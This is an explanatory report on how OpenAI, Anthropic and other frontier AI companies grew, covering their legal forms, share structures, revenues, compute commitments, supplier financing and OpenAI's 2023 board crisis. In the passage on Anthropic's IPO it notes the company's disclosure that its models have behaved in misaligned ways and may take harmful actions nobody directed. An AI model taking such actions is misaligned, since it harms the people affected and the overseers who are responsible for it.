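# How AI companies change as they grow: structure, incentives and safety governance

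## How research labs became large companies

A frontier AI company trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Five developers dominate the Western industry in late 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Ten years earlier, two of them did not exist and the other three were research groups with little or nothing to sell. Now each is either one of the most valuable companies in the world or part of one. This growth matters for safety because several of the founders said at the outset that the technology could be dangerous, promised to handle it with care, and built unusual legal structures to hold themselves to that promise.

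### The companies and their origins

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit set up to develop AI for the common good, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) recounts. Its founders included Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Elon Musk. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 and reorganised in 2025 as a public benefit corporation formally controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

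Seven people from OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. They left OpenAI because they worried about AI safety, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei is president.

The other three labs either started inside a rich company or became part of one within a few years. DeepMind started in London in 2010; Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Meta, then called Facebook, opened a research lab in 2013 under the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, and for years the lab was best known for publishing its work openly. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a rival to OpenAI. His rocket company SpaceX absorbed it in 2026, then listed on the stock market that June.

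### Growth in numbers

OpenAI and Anthropic are the easiest to follow from the outside because Google, Meta and SpaceX have other large businesses that obscure their labs' results. Much of the reporting on the two companies uses a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. A company that takes in $4 billion in one month can report a run rate of $48 billion even if its revenue over the past twelve months was far lower.

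| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Founding form | Nonprofit (2015) | Public benefit corporation (2021) |
| Income in 2023 | $2 billion (run rate) | $41 million (revenue for the year) |
| Income in 2026 | About $50 billion (run rate, end of November) | $33 billion (revenue, January to September) |
| Latest valuation | $1.25 trillion (private funding round) | About $1.6 trillion on existing shares, $2.2 trillion fully diluted (early December) |
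| Staff in 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| Staff in 2026 | 4,500 (March) | 5,300 (end of September) |

The early OpenAI figure comes from a post by Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer. She also gave run rates of $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Revenue Rises Via Compute Expansion*. Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power behind the models, grew at almost the same rate, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. The November run rate and the valuation are from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story. Anthropic's revenue figures are from Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

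Pasricha gave the 2023 staff counts in *Pro Weekly*; Anthropic had started that year with 85 people. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) took Anthropic's latest count from the company's own filing. OpenAI's latest count is less certain because Reuters repeated it from the Financial Times and could not verify it. Reuters also could not verify the Financial Times's report that OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 staff by the end of 2026.

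Press valuations of Anthropic on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, range from $1.3 trillion to $2 trillion, mostly because publications calculated them differently. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) used the opening price. By the close, the price had fallen to about $97. At that price, The Paypers (2026) valued the company at $1.3 trillion based on the shares then outstanding and $1.8 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts shares the company has promised, mainly to its staff. Two weeks later, the price was 45% above the $83 at which Anthropic had sold the stock. The table applies that later price to the same share counts, so its two valuations are estimates.

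OpenAI's revenue has caused more confusion. In September 2026 Axios and other outlets put its annualized revenue near $70 billion. In October a source told Reuters, according to The Paypers, that OpenAI had told investors the figure was $50 billion and that it projected $70 billion for the end of the year. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the gap to accounting. If a customer buys $100 of AI service through a cloud provider that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while OpenAI, on certain partner sales, records only its own $80. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two companies.

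The common claim that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI depends on how revenue is calculated. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter was about $17 billion, according to Gulf News, or $68 billion when multiplied by four. That is well above OpenAI's $50 billion but slightly below its restated $70 billion, although a quarterly average understates the pace at which a growing company ends the quarter. Run rates are also imprecise. They typically extrapolate from a single month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026), and OpenAI's version mixes active subscriptions with a projection of recent usage. Still, on any of these measures, both companies took in many times more in 2026 than in 2023.

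### Boards and legal forms

A company's board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, such as a merger or a new issue of shares. Managers run the business from day to day. Directors have fiduciary duties, which require them to take proper care over their decisions and to be loyal. The legal forms differ mainly in what the directors must be loyal to.

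The directors of a nonprofit must serve its stated purpose. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and while it may earn a surplus, it cannot pay that surplus out to owners. It also has no shares to sell, so it must rely on gifts, loans and its own income, which makes it hard to pay for data centres.

Directors of an ordinary corporation owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. They can still spend money on safety, because courts seldom second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith, and a board can usually argue that a careful product is good for profits in the long run. Their position is harder when they cannot make that argument. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave an example in an Associated Press report that Boston 25 News carried. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to own a public forum, Gadinis said, they would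 have breached their duties by refusing Musk's offer, because it was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's worth.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than stockholders' financial interests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the law requires them to balance those interests with the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". If Twitter had been a PBC, its board might have had to consider the public benefit and the people affected, as well as the price, when it sold the company.

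This duty is legally binding, unlike "Don't Be Evil", the slogan Google featured in its 2004 prospectus. But "balance" is a loose requirement. The law sets no weights, the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society, and few people have standing to sue over a neglected purpose. The form therefore protects directors who want to give up profit for safety, but does little to compel others to do so. Shareholders still tend to dislike it because it shifts power from them to the board. There is little precedent. Boston 25 News lists the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems among the few PBCs with publicly traded shares, and all are far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

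### Owning a company and controlling it

A share of stock usually carries both a claim on profits and a vote, but a company can separate the two by issuing several classes of shares. This lets a founder raise money from investors while keeping control rights, which are powers to vote, appoint directors or block decisions. A well-known example is super-voting stock, which gives its holders a larger percentage of the votes than of the company's ownership.

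Anthropic has gone further than most, with five classes of shares. The public buys Class A, which carries one vote per share. Class N has the same claim on profits but generally no votes, and its holders are mainly strategic business partners. The single Class F share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and it belongs to a company that the seven founders set up. Class T, which also has no claim on profits, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elect a majority of the board. Employees other than the founders receive Class E, which carries votes on only a few matters. The founders together own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times, so an outsider could own several times as much and still be outvoted by them on most matters.

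An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. To hold one in the United States, a company files a disclosure document called an S-1. The obvious reason to go public is to raise money. Friar told the Associated Press in April 2026 that public markets are much bigger than private ones, and that this matters "if you believe compute is a competitive advantage".

A listed company must also publish audited accounts and regular results, and investors can sue it over false statements. Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risk factors, according to Mint. In the first, the company discloses that its models have behaved in unintended or misaligned ways and may take harmful actions that nobody directed. Gadinis thinks the incentive to be transparent with investors could prove as powerful as the mechanisms in Anthropic's corporate structure. Anthropic has not yet published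 a full year of results as a listed company, so this is still a forecast.

One drawback of going public is that employees who hold stock can see from the daily share price what a delayed product does to their savings. OpenAI filed its own confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026 but said that it might wait, since some of the things it wanted to do, which it did not specify, were "likely easier as a private company".

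An IPO need not change who controls a company. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Controlled companies can skip some of the exchange's requirements on independent directors.

### Two expectations about growth

Most founders choose a standard corporation because investors are familiar with it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected safety and profit to conflict sometimes, and they did not want an ordinary duty to shareholders to determine the outcome, so they chose different structures. They did this when the companies were small and had little profit to give up. It is unclear whether those structures still work with trillions of dollars at stake.

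One answer is that commercial scale weakens safety commitments, even if nobody acts in bad faith. A large company has investors who paid a high price, staff whose wealth is in its stock, and customers who will leave if a competitor's model is better. It also has contracts to buy or lease computing power in future years, whatever its revenue turns out to be. Each makes it more expensive to delay a model. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, asks whether companies under pressure from Chinese open-source models, which answer more freely, will rethink their guardrails. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic already plays down in its filing both the danger of the technology and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The filing's tone is suggestive, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do in a crisis,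 because lawyers write a prospectus to sell shares.

The opposite expectation is that growth pays for safety. Researchers need access to the most capable models to study them, and those models are expensive to train. A company with large revenues can afford to do the research and turn away some business, and it can influence what governments and customers demand of the whole industry. A small, scrupulous laboratory that falls behind has none of these advantages, and it leaves the field to less careful competitors. Amodei made a version of this argument on the day of the listing, when he said that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". He had an interest in saying so, but the argument does not depend on his sincerity, and it explains why people who feared the technology could think it right to build a company around it.

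Both expectations could be partly right. A company might triple its spending on safety research and, in the same year, drop a promise to stop training under certain conditions, so budgets and headcounts cannot settle the dispute. Kreps says the real test comes if and when public benefit "becomes costly", and the companies' finances could support either expectation. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to withstand a long delay to any one model. But it has also committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, which it cannot pay for without selling much more than it does today.

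## What it costs to compete, and who pays

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a lot of cash and much larger bills on the way. Because it had to disclose its finances before listing, outsiders can follow in some detail how the need for compute changes a company.

### How a bigger model becomes a fixed bill

A more capable model usually takes more compute to train than its predecessor, and more again to serve the customers it attracts. AI companies can't buy compute on this scale at short notice, because someone first has to build the data centre, connect the power and make the chips. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). In August 2026, for example, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report* described Anthropic's six-year, $45 billion agreement with the London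 company Nscale for a site in West Virginia that should start running late in 2027.

AI companies book compute before they know how much they will need, so they can book too little or too much. Anthropic booked too little for the third quarter of 2026 and had to find another $5 billion of short-term compute at a much higher price. If it books too much, it pays for chips that nobody is using. Suppliers do not want to bear the risk of unused chips, so they ask for a guaranteed minimum. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and must pay the difference if it uses less, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains.

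A young company cannot fund such large purchase commitments from its own income. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had committed to about $55 billion of minimum purchases, after a year in which its revenue was $4.6 billion. It needed investors, who received shares, loans that can be converted into shares, and in one case terms that get worse for Anthropic if its revenue is lower than expected.

Fixed compute commitments can make it more expensive to delay a model for safety testing. Suppose a company owes $10 billion a quarter for compute and expects $14 billion of revenue, including $4 billion from a new model. If it holds the model back for a quarter to run more tests, its revenue falls to $10 billion while its compute bill stays the same, so it loses the whole surplus. If it rented compute by the hour, it could reduce the bill too.

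This applies more to releasing a model than to training one. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most 27% of it went to serving customers. At least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic runs all of this on one shared pool of chips, and its customers have wanted more than it could supply. If it stopped a training run for safety reasons, it could use some of the idle chips to sell more access to its existing models. A short pause might therefore cost little at first. The larger cost would come later, if competitors' models improved and customers left while the contracts still had years to run.

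### Anthropic's profit and its $80 billion loss

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.6 billion in 2025 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, but reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year.

An operating profit is what remains of revenue after the costs of running the business, such as compute, research and salaries. The net result also includes the effects of financing. Anthropic's loss came from the rising value of its shares, because it had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion through a note that converts into shares worth $1 billion, and the shares then triple in value. The note is now worth about $3 billion, and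 the company records the extra $2 billion as a loss, even though it hasn't paid out any cash.

Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May. Changes in the value of the company's notes and similar instruments accounted for about $72.4 billion of its first-half loss, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026). The operating loss for the same six months was $693 million. The revaluation reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company once the notes convert. But by Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and its first-half cash flow was positive at $3.9 billion, so the loss does not mean that it was running out of money.

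Anthropic is close to breaking even, and research is the main reason it does not earn more. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. In the third quarter it returned to an operating loss, of $567 million, after a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects another one or two profitable quarters before losses return.

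OpenAI is further from making a profit. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion and its costs at $34 billion, an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, and much of the difference again came from revaluing investors' claims.

### What the commitment totals count

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments, all from the same autumn, range from $265.6 billion to more than $900 billion because they include different things.

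| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Minimum purchases promised as of 30 June 2026, without equipment leases |
| $417 billion | Leases of compute and infrastructure that start in 2026 and 2027 and last one to 20 years |
| $518 billion | Planned spending with six partners, from a confidential draft of the prospectus |
| $782–807 billion | Every deal with a stated amount in the October prospectus, mixing minimums, ceilings and estimates |
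| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases as of 30 September |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total in its amended filing of 10 November |

Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported the $417 billion in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) gave the lengths of the leases. The $518 billion comes from *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. Tom's Hardware calculated the range of $782 billion to $807 billion itself because Anthropic had left the total blank. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains the $895.4 billion, and International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) has the November update.

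The Tom's Hardware sum includes at least $145 billion for Google-designed chips and AMD hardware that Anthropic expects to buy without having promised a fixed amount. Anthropic leaves such deals out of its own total of $895.4 billion, so the Tom's Hardware sum is not an early version of that total. Anthropic estimates these deals separately at $150 billion to $175 billion, which brings the combined total to more than $1 trillion.

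Most of the money is due years from now. Anthropic owes about $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic told investors that about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable whether it used the capacity or not. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue implies $68 billion a year, so the company has to keep growing to pay for what it has already ordered.

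### Renting from a competitor

The contract with SpaceX shows how large a single commitment can be. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. It had been intended for SpaceX's xAI unit, whose Grok models compete with Claude. The price was soon $1.25 billion a month, including space at a second site. By October the companies had expanded the deal to a maximum of $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once delivery was complete, which it expected in December.

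Three months at the full rate cost $9.3 billion, or about 55% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, for one supplier. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on all its compute. The 55% figure somewhat overstates the burden, because the full rate had not yet started in the third quarter and revenue is still rising. Even so, Anthropic would need $31 billion of revenue a quarter to bring the share down to 30%.

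Either company can cancel the contracts with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. The contracts could therefore end in late April and late June at the earliest, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). If Anthropic decided to slow down, it could cut about $37 billion a year in costs within months, whereas it cannot easily leave its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

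But SpaceX can use the same clause. Musk complained to Anthropic in February 2026 that its AI was "misanthropic and evil". If he wanted the chips back, Anthropic would have three months to replace them in a market where buying at short notice is expensive. His main reason not to take them back is money. One customer, which a source identified to Bloomberg as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. In November, the contract was due to end by the middle of 2027, according to an unconfirmed note on X. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Infobae found no report that either side had given notice.

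### Suppliers that own part of their customer

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute, resell its models, invest in it and compete with it. Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023, may invest another $20 billion, and has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing. Anthropic spends much of the money it raises on compute, including Amazon's, so Amazon gets some of its money back as cloud revenue.

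Amazon also benefits when Anthropic's valuation rises. In the third quarter of 2025 it recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $10.7 billion of gains on its investments in the same quarter, partly because of Anthropic. These were paper profits, since neither company had sold its shares.

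Chipmakers make similar arrangements. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply hardware that Anthropic expects to cost more than $20 billion. In November 2025, Nvidia announced it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud capacity, which runs on Nvidia chips. Payments to Microsoft, which owns about 27% of OpenAI, made up close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025.

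Anthropic has limited the say that an investor with this much at stake would normally expect in how the company is run. Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12%, its shares carry no votes, and it has no board seat or observer at board meetings. Alphabet's option to buy up to $10 billion of stock alongside the IPO was also for non-voting Class N shares. Neither company can use such shares to vote out a director who wants to delay a model.

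But a supplier can also gain leverage through its contracts, which share classes don't prevent. Amazon releases its $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity, so a slower build-out delays the funding. A deal with Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, ties Anthropic's borrowing costs to its revenue. Anthropic may pay part of its rent for Broadcom equipment by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), which cites Fortune. The interest rate is normally 9%, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, it rises to 13% and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price.

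Broadcom's terms matter even if it never threatens anyone, because Anthropic would pay more interest and give up more of the company if it held back a product for safety reasons and missed the conditions as a result. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have leverage, since 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their clouds. Anthropic warned investors that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

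### The dispute over circular financing

Critics call these arrangements circular because a supplier invests in a customer, the customer spends the money on the supplier's products, and both report growth. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) compared them with the dot-com boom, when equipment makers lent money to telecoms start-ups that bought their equipment. When the start-ups failed, the equipment makers lost both the money they had lent and the sales, some of which would not have happened without the loans.

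Stephanie Aliaga, a market strategist at JPMorgan Chase, thinks the comparison goes too far, because today's companies have more capital and a clearer way to make money. The Amazon figures partly support her. If Amazon provided every dollar it has invested, offered or agreed to lend, the total would be $48 billion, less than half of the $110 billion minimum that Anthropic owes it. The rest has to come from customers or other investors. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute also rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, though it fell again in the third. None of this was true of a start-up that lived on its supplier's loans. Aliaga still thinks the worry is reasonable, since nobody knows how long the chips will keep their value.

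It is harder to determine who bears the losses. In October 2026 a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom must pay the difference. For example, if $10 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. Broadcom's total exposure could reach about $43 billion.

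Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson thinks Broadcom has to offer such guarantees to compete with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some large buyers. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA points out that Google's chips would be harder to rent to others, because fewer companies can use them. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, notes that a guarantee may protect each lender while concentrating the risk in the wider financial system.

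Banks, chipmakers and cloud companies that depend on Anthropic's growth have a reason to dislike a slowdown, which matters for safety even if there is no crash. Some of the risk could also fall on the public. In November 2025, OpenAI's Sarah Friar suggested that the US government might help finance chips, then had to backtrack. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", according to WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025). He added that if one leading company failed, others would take its place.

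### OpenAI stays private for longer

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion (Your AI Reference, 2026). That would cover almost six years of operating losses at the 2025 rate, but only about a sixth of OpenAI's computing commitments. Spread evenly over four years, those commitments come to more than $180 billion a year, over three times its current run rate. If sales do not grow fast enough, OpenAI will have to keep raising money or renegotiate the commitments.

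OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing a week after Anthropic did, on 8 June according to PitchBook (2026). Altman later said the listing would not come that year, so 2027 is now the earliest date. Meanwhile, OpenAI has gone back to private investors. In September it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, somewhat higher than the valuation in its latest round.

### Two record listings

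SpaceX went public first. According to International Business Times UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* (2026), it aimed to raise $75 billion in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, in what would have been the largest IPO in history. The company needed the money, having lost $4.3 billion on revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of the year.

Anthropic's listing on 19 November was larger still. The offering raised about $81.3 billion at $83 a share, selling roughly 980 million shares, or about 7% of the company's outstanding stock. Existing shareholders sold some of those shares and keep the proceeds, so Anthropic did not receive all of that money. The company placed another $26 billion privately.

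### Pressure for speed and room to wait

The price the new shareholders paid makes sense only if Anthropic keeps growing. Fortune (2026) calculated that a company worth $2 trillion would need annual profits of $59 billion to $79 billion to match the average large technology stock. PitchBook estimated that even the $965 billion valuation of May 2026 depended on revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. That is at least five times Anthropic's current revenue, and the stock market has since valued the company far higher. A long pause would make these revenues and profits hard to reach, and the share price would fall.

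A falling share price puts pressure on a company indirectly. Staff who own shares become poorer, competitors can hire them more easily, and the next sale of shares brings in less money. The fall does not by itself force the company to do anything, especially when the founders can outvote public shareholders. Private investors wanted growth too, so much of this pressure predates the listing.

Investors also bought the stock after Dario Amodei had publicly called for slower AI development, which suggests that they don't worry much about talk of restraint. They may not have expected it to cost them anything. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and a slowdown that binds every competitor would threaten shareholders much less.

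The opposing claim, that cash lets a company delay a release, holds up well over a year or so. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and private placement totaled $107 billion. It owed $69.8 billion in commitments over the following 12 months. Together, the two sums would cover those commitments three times over without Anthropic selling anything, so holding back one model for a few months would not endanger it.

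Anthropic has less of a cushion after that, because its commitments average about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, not counting salaries or new contracts. With no revenue, its cash would run out around the start of 2029. Anthropic would still have revenue during a pause, but it would need much more than it has today to pay for the later years. Its total commitments are also still growing, and rose by another $5.5 billion between its filings of 2 and 10 November.

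## OpenAI: from nonprofit to a company under a foundation

OpenAI faced the cost of compute before Anthropic existed, and as a charity it had no shares to sell to pay for it. It has since changed its legal form in 2019 and 2025, and dropped a more radical plan in between. Both changes made it easier to raise money, and the nonprofit gave something up each time.

### A research charity

The founders announced OpenAI in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges. They chose a nonprofit because they wanted a laboratory that could compete with Google, then the leader in the field, without having to earn a return. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

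The board had full control of OpenAI, which was short of money. The nonprofit received less than $140 million in cash donations, including $38 million from Musk, and spent $51 million in 2018, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Its leaders considered many ways to pay for more compute, including a cryptocurrency, as Gold and Delouya reported in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (2026). Early in 2018, Musk proposed to take control himself, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into Tesla. The other founders refused, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and he left the board that year.

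### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI set up what it called a capped-profit company, a subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors but limited their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the stake earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. If it earned $400 million, still an excellent result for a venture investor, the investor would keep it all.

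The cap mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale that few start-ups reach. The founders had that case in mind because they thought a company with AGI might capture an enormous share of the world's wealth. OpenAI expected to give later investors lower caps. But The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a rate at which a 100-fold cap would exceed 1,000-fold within 13 years.

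The nonprofit gave up the first share of any profit but kept control of the subsidiary through its board. Most directors could not hold a stake in the subsidiary, and only those without one could vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019 and got no board seat. Its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it.

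In practice, the board came to depend on employees and on Microsoft, neither of which it could command. The work moved into the subsidiary, and the nonprofit's expenses fell to $3.3 million in 2019. Employees held stakes that grew with the company's value. Microsoft ran the data centres and paid for much of the computing, under a commitment that eventually reached $13 billion.

### Five days in November 2023

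On Friday, 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The four, who needed nobody else's permission, were chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two members were Altman himself and company president Greg Brockman. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did.

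The decision lasted five days. Brockman resigned within hours. On Sunday night the board named Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Soon afterwards Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. Microsoft had assured OpenAI's employees of jobs there, and more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Late on Tuesday the board agreed in principle to take Altman back.

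Many employees had a financial interest in Altman's return as well as loyalty to him. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. With Altman gone and the staff leaving, the sale was unlikely to go ahead near that price.

The directors could have held out. Toner had told executives, according to The New York Times, that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But the work would probably have continued elsewhere. Microsoft had a licence to the existing models, the computers to run them and a standing job offer to the people who had built the models. Most of OpenAI's staff might have moved to Microsoft, where no nonprofit would have had any say.

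The directors won some concessions. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman did not initially return to the board. Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct and regained his seat when it ended in March 2024.

The directors gave almost no explanation at the time and lost support as a result. Later disclosures suggest that they distrusted Altman more than they feared any particular model. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that trust had broken down. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not prompted the decision. OpenAI did not publish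 the full report.

In a May 2024 podcast, Toner put more weight on safety. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked all of it with the people concerned.

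These accounts can be reconciled, because outside directors judge a company's safety largely from what its executives tell them. If the directors stop believing the chief executive, they have a safety problem even when no product has caused harm.

The directors handled the episode badly, which makes it harder to say how much it proves about nonprofit control. They had not prepared the staff or Microsoft, and they published none of their evidence. A better-prepared board might have kept more support, but it would still have faced the share sale and Microsoft's job offers.

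### The plan to end nonprofit control

The crisis set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors also wanted OpenAI to restructure. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for their money back if it did not change its corporate structure within two years.

The board published its plan that December. The capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock and would run the business itself. The nonprofit would receive shares, lose control of the company and spend its money on charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The plan would have given investors what they wanted by removing the cap on their returns and the nonprofit's power to dismiss the chief executive. It would also have ended the arrangement OpenAI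 had presented as its main safeguard since 2019.

Former employees, legal scholars and charities opposed the plan in an open letter called *Not For Private Gain*. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board rejected the offer, but it made paying the nonprofit much less harder to justify.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, had the legal power to object. A Delaware charity has no shareholders to sue on its behalf, so the attorney general represents its beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, had opened a review in October 2024. She hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the terms and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta.

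On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The department had an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI largely agrees. Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the company made several changes because of its discussions with the attorneys general.

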